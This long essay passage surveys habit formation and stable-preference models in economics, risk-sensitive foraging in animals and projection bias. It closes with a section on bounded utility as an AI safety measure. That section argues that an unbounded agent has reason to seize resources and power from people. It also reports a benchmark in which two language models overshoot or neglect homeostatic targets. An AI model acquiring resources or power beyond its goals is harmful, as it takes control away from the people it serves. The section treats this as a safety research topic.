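Jacobs (2016), in *Accounting for Changing Tastes*, makes this objection in general terms. When behaviour changes, an economist can say that the utility function changed, or can look for something else that changed at the same time and add it to the function. If nothing suitable is visible, the economist can assume that something invisible changed, such as Stigler and Becker's human capital, which Jacobs gives as a prime example. Without limits on these additions, the result is as uninformative as the utility function that merely scores an agent for following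 its own policy. Jacobs adds that economists can test stability and rationality only together, because a surprising series of choices might mean either that the person's preferences changed or that the person acted irrationally.

Some of the programme's own explanations are open to this criticism. Stigler and Becker say that an advertisement changes people's beliefs, true or false, about what a product does for them, but not their tastes. If an advertisement convinces someone that a ring will bring prestige, the ring "produces" more prestige for that person. It is hard to see how an advertisement could ever count as changing a taste. Becker and Murphy had a different problem, because their original equation gave everyone who had never smoked the same stock of zero. They solved it by letting stressful events add to the stock directly.

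Stigler and Becker partly accept the charge. They call their hypothesis "trivial", since it is only advice to apply standard economic reasoning as widely as possible, but they also see it as a challenge to keep looking for explanations. Their main defence is that capital affects behaviour only through prices and incomes, and so has testable consequences. For example, if growing heroin use reflects a weak response to the price of euphoria, a tax on heroin should reduce addicts' use only slightly.

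This defence works for particular models. Once Becker and Murphy have specified how past smoking builds up the stock, smokers' response to a tax announcement can prove them wrong. The defence doesn't protect the general thesis, because an economist whose model fails can always propose another stock. The milk studies show that economists also need independent reasons for accepting or rejecting a stock. When the method implied that milk was addictive, economists questioned the method. A stock of milk capital would have fitted the data, but they didn't accept it because they had independent reasons to think that milk isn't addictive.

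### Is hunger a better case than music?

Measures such as blood sugar make such independent evidence much easier to get for hunger than for musical taste. Hunger also builds up and subsides in roughly the same way in everyone. We could test listeners' musical skill by asking them to recognise themes, but people can acquire the skill and still dislike the music. Stigler and Becker note that exposure increases the demand for good music only in some people, and say they would welcome an explanation of why some people become addicted to alcohol and others to Mozart.

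Hunger is also easier to foresee than a change in taste, such as coming to love opera. *Preference Discovery* cites evidence that people predict their enjoyment of familiar, immediate experiences fairly well but fail to predict changes in their own tastes. Even so, present hunger influenced what the office workers in Amsterdam ordered for the following week.

Eating differs from music and heroin because a recent meal usually makes people eat less. If S is the stock left by recent meals, a larger S lowers the marginal utility of food. Becker and Murphy's condition then fails, and their prediction about prices reverses. Someone who knows that dinner will be expensive should eat a bigger lunch, whereas a smoker who expects a tax should smoke less today. A myopic eater would have the usual lunch, so an experimenter could test whether people plan around their hunger. The experimenter would have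 to record what people eat and not just what they buy, because shoppers may buy food to store before a price rise.

Stable tastes can therefore explain hunger better than they explain a growing love of music. But this supports only a small part of Stigler and Becker's thesis. They wanted to account for differences between people and for changes that last for years, and few economists would have described getting hungry as a change of taste.

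### Modelling changes in taste directly

In *Arguing about Tastes*, Kreps (2023) wants economists to abandon fixed preferences and model how context and experience change what people want. Much of his argument concerns work, and he uses formal models of people motivated by the work itself to show how bonuses and other external incentives can be counterproductive.

Suppose an employee enjoys helping colleagues until the firm starts paying a bonus for each favour, and then cares only about the bonus. Stigler and Becker's followers could say that the payments ran down a stock of goodwill while the employee's utility function stayed the same. Kreps would say that the employee's tastes changed. If both accounts use the same rule for how payments affect the willingness to help, they predict the same behaviour. Kreps's approach therefore needs such a rule as much as theirs does. Without one, it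 could explain any behaviour by assuming a change in tastes, which is what Stigler and Becker complained about.

The accounts differ in what they can represent if the employee foresees the change and objects to it. Before the bonus, the employee hopes to go on helping colleagues for nothing, but afterwards prefers the money. A model with changing tastes can represent both preferences and the employee's attempt to persuade the firm not to introduce the bonus, whereas a fixed utility over histories cannot.

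## What do habit models in asset pricing show?

Kreps wants economists to model changes in taste directly. Economists who study share prices had already tried the opposite, keeping one fixed utility function and making it depend on past consumption. They did this because the usual function could not explain why shares earn so much more than government debt.

### The equity premium puzzle

From 1889 to 2000, US shares returned an average of 8.06 per cent a year after inflation, while nearly riskless debt returned 1.14 per cent. The gap of 6.92 percentage points is the equity premium. In *The Equity Premium in Retrospect*, Mehra and Prescott (2003) calculate that a dollar put into shares in 1926 grew to $266.47 in real terms by 2000, while a dollar in Treasury bills grew to $1.71. Shares should earn more because they are riskier, but Mehra and Prescott showed in 1985 that the standard theory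 predicts a far smaller gap.

In that theory, the utility of consuming c is c^(1−γ)/(1−γ), where γ measures risk aversion and γ = 1 gives Bernoulli's logarithm. Investors dislike shares only to the extent that shares do badly when consumption is low. The predicted premium is roughly γ times the variance of consumption growth, which is small because consumption grows very steadily. With γ at 10, the highest value Mehra and Prescott consider plausible, the premium is at most 1.4 per cent. Matching the historical figure requires a γ of about 48.

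Bernoulli's agent values an even chance of $50 or $150 at $86.60. An agent with a γ of 10 values it at $54.00, and one with a γ of 48 at $50.74, barely more than the worst outcome.

High risk aversion also makes the predicted interest rate too high. People with a high γ want to even out their consumption over time, so if they expect to be richer later, they try to borrow now, which pushes up the interest rate. At a γ of 10, the theory implies a riskless rate of 12.7 per cent.

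### Consumption above a habit

One response was to make utility depend on how far consumption exceeds a habit stock, a running average of past consumption. If X is the habit, the utility of one period becomes

(c − X)^(1−γ)/(1−γ).

Suppose someone consumes 100 and has a habit of 80. A 10 per cent fall in consumption halves the surplus, from 20 to 10, so a small risk to consumption is a large risk to the surplus, which is what the person cares about. Economists measure this sensitivity by the curvature of utility, the percentage by which the value of an extra unit falls when consumption rises by 1 per cent. With consumption c, a habit X raises the curvature from γ to γc/(c − X), which is 5γ in this example.

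*By Force of Habit* (Campbell and Cochrane, 1999) justifies habit formation on the psychological ground that people respond less to a stimulus as it is repeated. It adds that habits could explain why people fear recessions so much, even though a recession reduces output only slightly compared with a few years of growth.

The habit may be internal or external. An internal habit depends on the agent's own past consumption, and a farsighted agent foresees that consuming more today will raise it, as Becker and Murphy's smoker foresees the effect of a cigarette. An external habit depends on other people's consumption, which the agent takes as given. Both allow a fixed utility over histories, but with an external habit the history must include other people's consumption.

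### Covering the cost of a habit

*Habit Formation* (Constantinides 1990) uses an internal habit to explain the equity premium without assuming extreme risk aversion. The argument depends on the difference between risking this year's consumption and risking wealth.

Suppose a saver's habit each year is 80 per cent of last year's consumption, γ is 2, and the interest rate and the saver's discount rate are both 5 per cent. The saver has wealth of 2,100 and consumes 100 a year. The wealth must cover the habit, which is 80 this year, before it can provide any surplus. If the saver consumed only the habit, it would fall to 64 next year, 51.2 the year after, and so on. This series costs 336 in today's money, which leaves 1,764 for surpluses.

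Suppose instead that the saver's habit is 80 per cent of what the neighbours consumed last year, and that they always consume 100. The habit then stays at 80 however little the saver consumes, so covering it takes 1,680 and leaves only 420.

| | Internal habit | External habit |
|---|---|---|
| Wealth needed to cover the habit | 336 | 1,680 |
| Wealth left for surpluses | 1,764 | 420 |
| Curvature over consumption | 10 | 10 |
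| Risk aversion over wealth | 2.4 | 10 |
| Consumption in the first year after wealth rises 10 per cent | 102.4 | 110 |
| Consumption in the long run | 111.9 | 110 |

Risk aversion over wealth is γ times the ratio of total wealth to the wealth left for surpluses. The saver with the internal habit is therefore about as cautious in a bet on wealth as someone with no habit and a γ of 2.4, despite having a curvature of 10. After a loss, this saver can cut consumption gradually while the habit fades. In Campbell and Cochrane's formula, risk aversion over wealth equals curvature multiplied by the percentage change in consumption that follows a 1 per cent change in wealth. In the table, this saver's consumption initially rises by only 0.24 per cent for each 1 per cent of extra wealth, so risk aversion over wealth is 10 × 0.24, or 2.4.

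They object that this slow adjustment doesn't fit the evidence. People's consumption is hard to predict from one year to the next, and if anything people spend windfalls faster than standard theory implies. If everyone adjusted slowly, national consumption would also vary far more over long periods than it does.

Kareen Rozen's *Foundations of Intrinsic Linear Habit Formation* (2010) gives axioms for preferences that can be represented with an internal habit that depends linearly on past consumption. Her central idea is to wean people off a habit by compensating them for it. Suppose the saver had consumed 110 last year instead of 100, which makes this year's habit 88 instead of 80. An extra 8 this year restores the surplus, but consuming it raises next year's habit, so the saver then needs an extra 6.4, then 5.12, and so on. With these amounts added to every option, the saver ranks the options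 exactly as someone with the lower habit would. An experimenter could in principle look for such a series of amounts without first assuming a utility function.

### Dividing by the habit

Abel (1990), in *Asset Prices under Habit Formation and Catching Up with the Joneses*, proposed a utility function that covers both kinds of habit and uses the ratio c/X instead of the difference c − X. Abel calls the case where the habit is other people's past consumption "catching up with the Joneses".

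This small change removes the effect on risk aversion. The utility (c/X)^(1−γ)/(1−γ) is the ordinary utility of c multiplied by X^(γ−1), so at any given moment the habit only rescales the curve, as hunger did for Ada in the canteen, and relative risk aversion stays at γ. An agent with a ratio habit wants more when its neighbours consume more, but it does not become more cautious about gambles over this year's consumption.

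Abel reported that the equity premium could be as large as the historical one for some parameter values. Mehra and Prescott calculate that, in their setting, the ratio habit doesn't change the premium for any given γ. They say it does ease the interest-rate problem, because people who expect their neighbours to get richer save more to keep up, which holds interest rates down.

### Caution that rises and falls

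Campbell and Cochrane returned to the difference between consumption and habit, and made the habit external and slow-moving. Their central quantity is the surplus consumption ratio, S = (C − X)/C, the share of consumption that exceeds the habit. The curvature of utility is γ/S. They set γ at 2, and the normal value of S works out at 0.057, so the habit is usually about 6 per cent below consumption and the curvature is about 35. In a recession that lowers S to 0.03, the curvature rises to about 67. If the habit did not change, a 2.8 per cent fall in consumption would lower S that far.

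The table shows what the change means for someone who consumes 100 and faces an even chance of gaining or losing 2 this period.

| Surplus ratio S | Habit | Curvature | Most the person would pay to avoid the gamble |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no habit) | 0 | 2 | 0.04 |
| 0.094 (strongest boom) | 90.6 | 21 | 0.43 |
| 0.057 (normal) | 94.3 | 35 | 0.70 |
| 0.03 (recession) | 97 | 67 | 1.33 |

The person's utility function is the same in every row. Its formula does not include the date, so by Strotz's argument the person's plans stay consistent too. A person's caution can therefore vary widely under a fixed history utility. Someone who measured this person's caution during a recession and assumed it was the same in a boom would overestimate it threefold.

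In this model, an agent is most cautious when its consumption is barely above its habit, and it takes more risks as its consumption rises further above it. This counts against any hope that abundance makes an agent careful. The utility is undefined when consumption falls below the habit, so the model doesn't predict behavior there, although some animals close to starvation take more risks.

This changing caution also explains share prices in the model. When consumption falls towards the habit, investors become less willing to hold shares, so prices drop until the expected return is high enough for investors to hold them. *The Habit Habit* (Cochrane, 2016) gives the example of an investor who knows that shares are cheap but is about to lose a job and can't take the risk.

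Such an investor would also like to borrow until times improve, which would push interest rates up. But the greater danger also makes the investor want to save, which pushes rates down. Campbell and Cochrane chose the rule for the habit so that the two effects cancel exactly and the riskless rate stays constant. They built the steady rate into the model, so it doesn't count as one of the model's successes. Cochrane acknowledges this, calling the model "proudly reverse-engineered".

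Campbell and Cochrane chose γ to match the ratio of the average premium to its standard deviation in US data from 1947 to 1995. Matching the ratio did not guarantee matching either figure, but the model came close to both. It produced an average premium of 6.64 per cent with a standard deviation of 15.2 per cent, compared with 6.69 and 15.7 per cent in the data.

The model relies on high risk aversion to achieve this. Risk aversion over wealth is about 80 in normal times, never falls below about 60, and reaches the hundreds in deep recessions. This risk aversion exceeds the curvature of utility because someone who becomes richer while others do not moves permanently further above the habit, feels less need to save against bad times, and so at first raises consumption by a larger percentage than wealth has risen. Cochrane accepts that the model doesn't solve this part of the puzzle, but adds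 that no other model has solved the whole puzzle either.

### When the habit catches up

These investors are never satiated, since a larger surplus is always worth a little more. Suppose instead that an agent wants a surplus of 10 and gains nothing from a larger one. It starts with a habit of 100, and each year the habit moves halfway towards that year's consumption. The agent raises its consumption to 110 and keeps it there.

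| Year | Habit, with consumption at 110 | Surplus | Consumption that would give a surplus of 10 every year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 10 | 110 |
| 2 | 105 | 5 | 115 |
| 3 | 107.5 | 2.5 | 120 |
| 4 | 108.75 | 1.25 | 125 |
| 5 | 109.38 | 0.62 | 130 |

The agent is fully satisfied in the first year, but if it keeps consuming the same amount, it has almost nothing above its habit by the fifth. To stay satisfied, it must consume 5 more each year than the year before, and by the twentieth year it needs 205. Its returns diminish within any single year, so it stops at a definite point, but the habit raises that point every year without limit.

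Hunger differs from habit because a meal doesn't raise the amount of food the body needs. In Keramati and Gutkin's model, the set point stays at 10 however often the animal reaches it. The agent in the table has a set point equal to its habit plus 10, and reaching that set point raises it.

Foresight doesn't necessarily stop an agent from consuming more each year. If resources are free, a farsighted agent with an internal habit does best by taking 110, then 115, then 120, because this gives it the greatest possible utility in every year. If resources are limited, it has a reason to hold back, since consuming more now means it will need more resources to satisfy its later wants. An agent with an external habit doesn't have that reason. Each member of a group can try to stay 10 above what the others recently consumed, and together they raise the habit for everyone.

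How much satiation survives depends on how far the habit catches up with consumption. If the habit settles at 80 per cent of consumption, the agent can keep a surplus of 10 indefinitely by consuming 50. If it settles at 95 per cent, the agent must consume 200. A partial habit therefore raises the consumption needed for lasting satiation, but only a complete habit makes it impossible at any constant level of consumption.

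### Destroying consumption to lower a habit

If high consumption makes later consumption less satisfying, an agent might gain by consuming less for a while. Lars Ljungqvist and Harald Uhlig found in 2015 that this happens in Campbell and Cochrane's model. A government can raise welfare in the model by destroying some of everyone's consumption for a month, because this lowers the habit.

This happens because, under the rule for the habit, a 1 per cent change in consumption moves the surplus ratio by a larger percentage when the ratio is already low. Suppose consumption is 100 and the habit is 94.30. If consumption drops by about 1 per cent, the rule lowers the habit to 94.22. When consumption jumps back to 100, the surplus ratio starts from a lower level, so it rises by more than it fell, and the habit falls again, to 94.14. The surplus has then grown from 5.70 to 5.86. If the episode lasts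 only a moment, the consumer gives up almost no consumption.

*The Fragile Benefits of Endowment Destruction* (Campbell and Cochrane, 2015), a reply by the model's creators, confirms that in monthly steps, destroying a tiny amount of the endowment lowers utility but destroying somewhat more raises it. Campbell and Cochrane then repeat the calculation in daily steps, so that the surplus ratio adjusts throughout the fall and the recovery. The recovery then retraces the fall exactly, and the benefit disappears. They regard the original result as a pathology of the monthly approximation, since it implies that a millisecond power cut could make everyone better off by resetting their habits.

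Not every habit has this problem. For the saver whose habit is 80 per cent of last year's consumption, giving up one unit now lowers next year's habit by 0.8 units, which is worth 0.76 units today, less than the unit given up.

Campbell and Cochrane also point out that, with an external habit, a theorist can add any function of total consumption to everyone's utility without changing anyone's choices, because no individual can affect the total. A suitable addition would make destroying consumption harmful even in monthly steps. We therefore can't tell from asset prices whether destroying consumption helps people. Pollak's bonus for past artichokes raised the same difficulty.

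An engineer who builds a farsighted agent with an internal habit has to decide how past consumption affects that habit, because the agent will plan around the rule. Under the monthly rule, the agent would have a reason to starve itself briefly to enjoy later consumption more, much as the food-and-rest agent put off its meal when nothing penalised hunger.

### The evidence for habits

Campbell and Cochrane used their model to predict share prices from a century of US consumption data, then compared the predictions with actual prices. The predictions followed the boom of the 1920s and the slump of the 1970s, but exaggerated the crash of the Great Depression. They failed in the early 1990s, when share prices rose despite slow consumption growth. Cochrane later found that a simple version of the habit tracked prices well through the 2008 financial crisis.

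Constantinides's model is more sensitive to the choice of period. Chapman (2002), in *Does Intrinsic Habit Formation Actually Resolve the Equity Premium Puzzle?*, traced the model's success to data from before 1948, when consumption behaved very differently.

Athanasoulis and Sussman (2004), in *Habit Formation and the Equity-Premium Puzzle*, doubt that habits explain anything that greater risk aversion would not. If the habit is a fraction λ of consumption, the curvature of utility is γ/(1 − λ). In a two-period economy, raising λ while lowering γ to keep the curvature at 1 or 3 hardly changed the equity premium. In an economy with many periods, changes in the habit raised the premium slightly but also made the riskless interest rate fluctuate unrealistically.

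Their objection is strong against external habits, and Cochrane largely concedes it. It is weaker against Constantinides, because the objection holds curvature over consumption fixed, while most intuitions about reasonable risk aversion come from bets on wealth. The saver with the internal habit has a curvature of 10 but would make ordinary choices in such bets. The windfall objection to Constantinides is better, since real people do not seem to adjust their spending so slowly.

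If habits make people's caution vary, households should also hold a larger share of their savings in stocks after they become richer. Markus Brunnermeier and Stefan Nagel (2008) tested this in *Do Wealth Fluctuations Generate Time-Varying Risk Aversion?*, using a long-running survey of American families. They found that changes in wealth had almost no effect on the share of liquid savings that families held in risky assets. Families mostly left their portfolios alone and rebalanced them slowly.

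This counts against habits close to consumption, which imply large swings in risk aversion, but it is weaker evidence against mild ones. When the saver with the internal habit becomes 10 per cent richer, risk aversion over wealth falls only from 2.38 to 2.34, which would be hard to detect in a household survey. Inertia could also hide a change in what families would choose if they reconsidered.

More direct estimates of habit strength vary widely. In *Habit Formation in Consumption*, Tomas Havranek, Marek Rusnak and Anna Sokolova (2017) collected 597 estimates from 81 studies. On a scale where 0 means no habit and 1 means that people judge consumption entirely against its past level, the average was 0.4. Estimates from national data averaged 0.6, while those from individual households averaged 0.1. The gap remained after they accounted for differences in method.

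Many of these studies compare consumption with its level one period earlier, so they could miss a habit that builds up over years, as Campbell and Cochrane's does. If the household figure is right, habit hardly affects satiation. An agent that wants a surplus of 10 could stay satisfied by consuming about 11, whereas under the national figure it would need to consume 25.

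## Do animals and people act on one lifetime utility?

Foraging theory, which studies how animals search for food, provides the best case for recasting drives as a fixed utility. It shows how an animal's attitude to risk can reverse with hunger while its goal stays the same. Biologists can control how hungry a bird is before offering it a choice, whereas economists can only infer an investor's habit.

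### A bird that must survive the night

Suppose a small bird in winter needs 10 units of food in reserve at nightfall to live until morning. It has time for one more choice, between a patch that always yields 3 units and a patch that yields 0 or 6 with equal probability. If it has 8 units, the steady patch takes it to 11 and it survives, while the variable patch leaves it at 8 or 14, so it survives half the time. If it has 6 units, the steady patch takes it only to 9 and it dies, while the variable patch leaves it at 6 or 12, so it survives half the time. The bird should choose the steady patch at 8 units and the variable patch at 6.

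One utility function explains both choices, even though hunger seems to have made the bird prefer risk. The function assigns 1 to any day that ends with at least 10 units and 0 to any other. For the bird at 6 units, the first three extra units are worth nothing and the next three are worth 1. Its returns increase, so the function is convex over this range and the gamble is better than getting its average payoff for certain. For the bird at 8 units, the first three extra units are worth 1 and the next three are worth nothing, so its returns diminish.

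Keramati and Gutkin's agent has a set point of 10 and a drive equal to the squared distance from it. At 4 units, this agent prefers the sure 3, whereas the bird would gamble because it can survive only by winning. Investors in the habit models become more cautious as their consumption falls towards the habit. Need makes an agent take risks when it must reach a threshold and falling slightly short is as bad as falling far short.

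The bird's best choice also depends on how much of the day is left. The table shows its chance of survival if it always makes the best choice.

| Reserves | At nightfall | One choice left | Two choices left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1/4 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 1/2 |
| 6 | 0 | 1/2 | 1 |
| 8 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

With two choices left, a bird at 6 units should visit the steady patch twice and reach 12. *A critical review of risk-sensitive foraging* (Houston and Rosenström, 2023) explains that the value of food jumps at the threshold only at dusk. Earlier in the day, the value rises along an S-shaped curve, because a bird below the threshold still has time to reach it. If the bird has to survive many days, the curve shows diminishing returns instead, because it is better not to start the next day with very low reserves.

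Stephens derived a general version of this result in 1981, the energy-budget rule. Suppose a bird starts with reserves x₀, gains g per hour on average from either patch, and has T hours to reach the threshold x*. If it uses one patch throughout and its total gain follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, its chance of survival is

Φ((x₀ + gT − x*)/σ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the bird expects to end above the threshold, the numerator is positive and a smaller σ helps. If it expects to fall short, a larger σ helps. For example, a bird that needs 10 units and expects 12 survives 98 per cent of the time with a standard deviation of 1, but 69 per cent with a standard deviation of 4. If it expects only 8, the figures are 2 and 31 per cent.

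A well-fed bird may also gamble if it has something further to gain. Houston and Rosenström describe a model with a second threshold, at which the animal has enough food to breed as well as survive. Suppose survival alone is worth 5, survival with breeding is worth 7, and breeding requires 14 units of food. For a bird with 9 units, a certain gain of 3 is worth 5, because the bird survives but can't breed. An even chance of gaining 1 or 5 is worth 6, because the bird survives either way and breeds half the time. An even chance of gaining 0 or 6 is worth only 3.5, because the bird dies if it gains 0. The bird should therefore choose the intermediate risk, as rufous hummingbirds did in one experiment.

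Biologists usually equate utility with reproductive value, which depends on an animal's prospects of surviving and breeding. They can estimate it without looking at the animal's choices, so those choices can prove a model wrong. This kind of utility is therefore less vulnerable to the complaint that a utility function can fit any behaviour.

### Juncos and later tests

In *Energy Budgets, Risk and Foraging Preferences in Dark-Eyed Juncos (Junco hyemalis)*, Caraco (1981) tested these ideas on four juncos, which are small North American songbirds. Each lived in an aviary at 10°C with ten hours of light a day, and needed about 765 millet seeds a day to maintain its weight. After an early feed and some hours without food, the bird chose 25 times between two dishes that gave the same average number of seeds, such as always 3 seeds or an even chance of 0 or 6. Before these choices, it had 24 practice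 trials to learn what each dish offered. Caraco counted a preference if the bird chose the same dish at least 18 times.

| Food supply | Hours without food | Seeds per hour afterwards | Preferred constant dish | No clear preference | Preferred variable dish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than enough | 1 | 120 | 26 | 6 | 2 |
| Roughly enough | 2 | 90 | 11 | 16 | 3 |
| Too little | 4 | 60 | 0 | 1 | 19 |

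Caraco and colleagues had seen the same switch in yellow-eyed juncos a year earlier. But the birds were probably not calculating their chances of survival. Those with too little food still needed about 602 seeds, while 60 an hour for the remaining 4.5 hours would bring only 270, and winning every gamble would bring at most 540. A bird with some fat could survive on less than it needed to keep its weight constant, so gambling might still have helped it, but a rough rule, such as gambling when food is scarce, would explain the results just as well.

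Most later experiments did not find the switch. Houston and Rosenström cite a 2013 review by Kacelnik and El Mouden, in which only 10 of 35 studies found it when researchers changed the animals' energy budgets. Rats, monkeys and people also often return to a gamble after winning and leave it after losing, but under the energy-budget rule an animal should never leave a gamble because it lost, since the loss puts it even further behind.

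These failures don't rule out a fixed utility, because the researchers may have misjudged which threshold matters or what environment the animal evolved to expect. Hidden differences in hunger can also make consistent animals look inconsistent. Schuck-Paim, Pompilio and Kacelnik trace some of starlings' apparent irrationality to differences in their energy reserves (*State-Dependent Decisions Cause Apparent Violations of Rationality in Animal Choice*). But a biologist who adjusts the threshold after every failed test loses the advantage of a utility that doesn't depend on the choices it explains.

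### Foods that animals met when hungry

Stronger evidence against a fixed utility comes from experiments in which the options give identical rewards. In *Energetic state during learning affects foraging choices in starlings*, Marsh and colleagues (2004) trained twelve wild-caught starlings to peck two coloured keys for food. The birds used one key when hungry and the other after a feed, in separate sessions. Both keys gave the same food, and each bird had the same number of rewarded trials with each. When the birds could choose, they significantly preferred the key they had used when hungry.

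If the starlings valued food only by how much they needed it now, they would value the two keys equally, however hungry they were. But a bird loses nothing by preferring one of two identical rewards, so the preference might be a harmless way of breaking a tie. Pompilio and Kacelnik, in *State-dependent learning and suboptimal choice*, therefore tested whether the preference persisted when it meant a longer wait. Food always came 10 seconds after a peck at the key the starlings had learned about when well fed, and 10, 12.5, 15 or 17.5 seconds after a peck at the other key, depending on the experiment. Starlings sometimes chose the longer wait for the same food, although the extra delay affected how strongly they preferred that key.

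Insects behave similarly. Pompilio, Kacelnik and Spence Behmer gave locusts peppermint-flavoured grass when hungry and lemon-flavoured grass when less hungry. The locusts later preferred peppermint (*Locust research could tell us why Elvis preferred peanut butter sandwiches*, 2006). The preference reversed when the researchers swapped the flavours, so the locusts had not simply liked peppermint from the start.

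In *Testing cognitive models of decision-making*, Kacelnik, Vasconcelos and Monteiro (2022) call this state-dependent valuation learning and report it in starlings, pigeons, fish and grasshoppers. Hunger during learning affected the animals' preferences, but hunger at the time of choice did not. Kacelnik and colleagues conclude that animals attach a value to each option as they experience it and later compare the stored values.

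Keramati and Gutkin's reward shows how this could happen. The same meal can be worth 20 to a hungry animal and 4 to one that is nearly full. An animal that stores one value for each key will remember 20 for the key it used when hungry and 4 for the key it used when nearly full. Both keys give the same meal, so at least one stored value is always wrong. An animal that stored a separate value for each key at each level of hunger would avoid the error, but it would have much more to learn. *Modeling the effects of motivation on choice and learning in the basal ganglia* reproduces the animals' preference in simulations whose learning signal depends on the animal's state.

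The preference may not last. Fox and Kyonka (2014), in *Choice and timing in pigeons under differing levels of food deprivation*, found that in the first session of choices pigeons preferred the signal they associated with hunger, but they showed no preference in the second.

Biologists disagree about whether valuing food this way helps animals survive. Kacelnik and colleagues think it usually does, because outside the laboratory an animal's hunger often reflects how much a food source benefits it. McNamara, Trimmer and Houston argued in 2012 that natural selection could favour state-dependent valuation. *Is state-dependent valuation more adaptive than simpler rules?* (Halpern and Seeman, 2016) replies that a simpler mechanism based on an animal's limited ability to compute performs better in the same simulated environment. Even if state-dependent valuation is useful on average, a starling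 that waits longer for identical food is not maximising a fixed utility over food and hunger. A theorist could fit its choices with a history utility that rewards pecking whichever colour it first saw when hungry, but this would only restate what the bird does.

### Present wants and future choices

People make a different mistake by letting their present condition influence choices about the future. Office workers in Read and van Leeuwen's experiment did this when they ordered snacks in advance, although they also allowed for how hungry they would be at delivery. They seem to have foreseen that their wants would change but underestimated by how much.

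Conlin, O'Donoghue and Vogelsang (2007), in *Projection Bias in Catalog Orders*, looked for this error in orders of cold-weather clothing. They examined returns rather than sales, because a cold day might increase sales just by reminding people to buy a coat. Coats ordered on colder days should be returned more often if the cold makes customers overestimate how useful a coat will be, but not if they judge this correctly. They estimated that when the temperature on the order date was 30°F (about 17°C) lower, the probability of a return was 3.95 per cent higher. This is a small effect. If 15 in every 100 items were normally returned, for example, the number would rise to about 15.6.

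Larger purchases show the same influence. *Projection Bias in the Car and Housing Markets* covers more than 40 million vehicle sales and 4 million house sales. The weather at the time of purchase strongly affected whether people bought convertibles, four-wheel drives and black cars. Swimming pools and central air conditioning added more to the value of houses sold in hot weather, although buyers would own the houses through many winters.

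### A fixed utility with a faulty forecast

George Loewenstein, Ted O'Donoghue and Matthew Rabin proposed a model of these errors in *Projection Bias in Predicting Future Utility* (2003). In their model, people have a fixed utility u(c, s), where c is what they consume and s is their condition at the time, such as how hungry they are. Someone in condition s′ who tries to predict the value of c in condition s arrives at

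(1 − α)u(c, s) + αu(c, s′).

The number α, between 0 and 1, measures projection bias. At 0, a person predicts their future wants correctly, and at 1, they assume their present wants will last.

The model can give a single utility to the shopper who preferred a salad at nine and a cake at noon. Suppose salad is worth 5 and cake 8 when she is hungry at noon, while salad is worth 7 and cake 0 just after breakfast at nine. If α is one half, she predicts at nine that the noon salad will be worth 6 and the cake 4. The apparent conflict between her morning and noon preferences is then a forecasting mistake. If she pays a pound for a binding salad order, she gets a lunch worth 4 after the fee instead of one worth 8. The same payment might be sensible if her morning ranking were a considered judgement about how she should eat.

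Varying her breakfast while keeping her noon hunger the same could test which explanation is right. How full she is at nine should affect a biased forecast but not a considered judgement. The snack experiment made this comparison, and its result favours projection bias. Projection bias also explains the coats, cars and houses, since in each case the buyer's present condition influences a purchase for later use.

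People with projection bias have a fixed utility, but their choices do not maximise it. An economist who inferred their utility from orders placed in advance would get a mixture of their present and future wants. To separate the two, the economist also needs to see what people choose to consume immediately, because those choices require no forecast.

Projection bias can't explain every change of mind. Someone who is equally hungry when ordering a snack and when receiving it should forecast correctly, so the model predicts no switch from fruit to chocolate. An extra discount on all but immediate payoffs can explain that switch, but it makes the person dynamically inconsistent, which rules out a single history utility.

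The model also doesn't explain the starlings' preference. Both keys give the same food, so the formula assigns them the same value whatever α and present hunger are. We could replace present hunger in the formula with the animal's hunger when it learned about each food. This would keep the utility fixed and attribute the error to memory instead of foresight. The revised formula would predict that swapping the foods during training reverses the preference, as it did in the locusts. If the animal keeps learning, the preference should also fade once it has eaten both foods at the same level of hunger, which may be why the pigeons had lost their preference by the second session.

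## What safety should diminishing returns give an AI?

A starling may peck the wrong key, but it stops once it is full. An AI that always gains from having more, by contrast, has a reason to take resources and power from people. Researchers who want to give AI systems diminishing returns hope for four benefits:

- Stopping: an agent that has enough of something has no reason to get more.
- Balance: an agent with several goals attends to the ones that are furthest behind.
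- Small stakes: no single goal can add more than a limited amount of utility, so none justifies extreme measures.
- Caution: the agent prefers a modest sure gain to a gamble on seizing power.

A utility function can provide some of these safety properties without the others. If the value of each goal is the logarithm of what the agent has achieved, the agent balances its goals but never stops, and the value of a single goal has no upper limit. If the value rises linearly to a target and then stays flat, the agent stops at the target, but below it the agent has no reason to divide its effort evenly.

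### Goals with targets

Penalising the square of each distance from a target gives an agent reasons both to stop and to balance its goals. The agent's reward is

−Σ wᵢ(targetᵢ − actualᵢ)²,

where wᵢ is the importance of goal i. Suppose an agent has two equally important goals, each with a target of 10 and a present level of 4, and can add six units in total. Putting all six into one goal leaves a penalty of 36, while adding three to each leaves a penalty of 18. Once both levels reach 10, any further unit makes the agent worse off. This is homeostasis, the regulation of levels around set points, as in Keramati and Gutkin's model.

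The stakes are small only near the targets. An agent that is 1,000 units short has a penalty of a million, so it might go to great lengths to catch up. Uncertainty can also keep an agent busy at its target. If an agent wants exactly 100 paperclips in a bin and sees a 1 per cent chance that one will go missing, the expected penalty is 0.01, so guarding the bin still helps slightly. The agent stops only if guarding carries a larger penalty than the one it prevents. A dislike of effort could add that penalty, unless the agent can delegate the job to a helper that doesn't mind effort.

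Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025), in *BioBlue*, tested whether language models can keep to goals of this kind. They gave Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini ten runs of 100 steps each. At every step, the model received the current levels, its rewards and the full history, and replied with the amounts it would consume. Each level had a target of 100 and also changed at random. For each level more than 10 units from its target, the model lost 10 points per unit of deviation, while it gained only one point per unit consumed.

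With one level to regulate, both models mostly succeeded. With two independent levels, they often coped at first, but in some runs they later pushed one level far above its target. In the most extreme run, GPT-4o mini kept the first level within a few units of its target while steadily increasing its consumption for the second. At step 99 it consumed 325 units, and the second level was 10,984 above target. For that step it received 325 points for consumption and a penalty of about 110,000.

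Another test used two goals with logarithmic rewards and let the model divide up to 10 units between them at each step. In one run, Claude 3.5 Haiku gave units to both goals at first, but from step 11 it gave them all to the first goal. The final totals were 1,076 and 154. At that point, ten more units would have added nearly seven times as much reward if given to the second goal rather than the first. An explicit hint to balance the goals helped but did not prevent all such failures.

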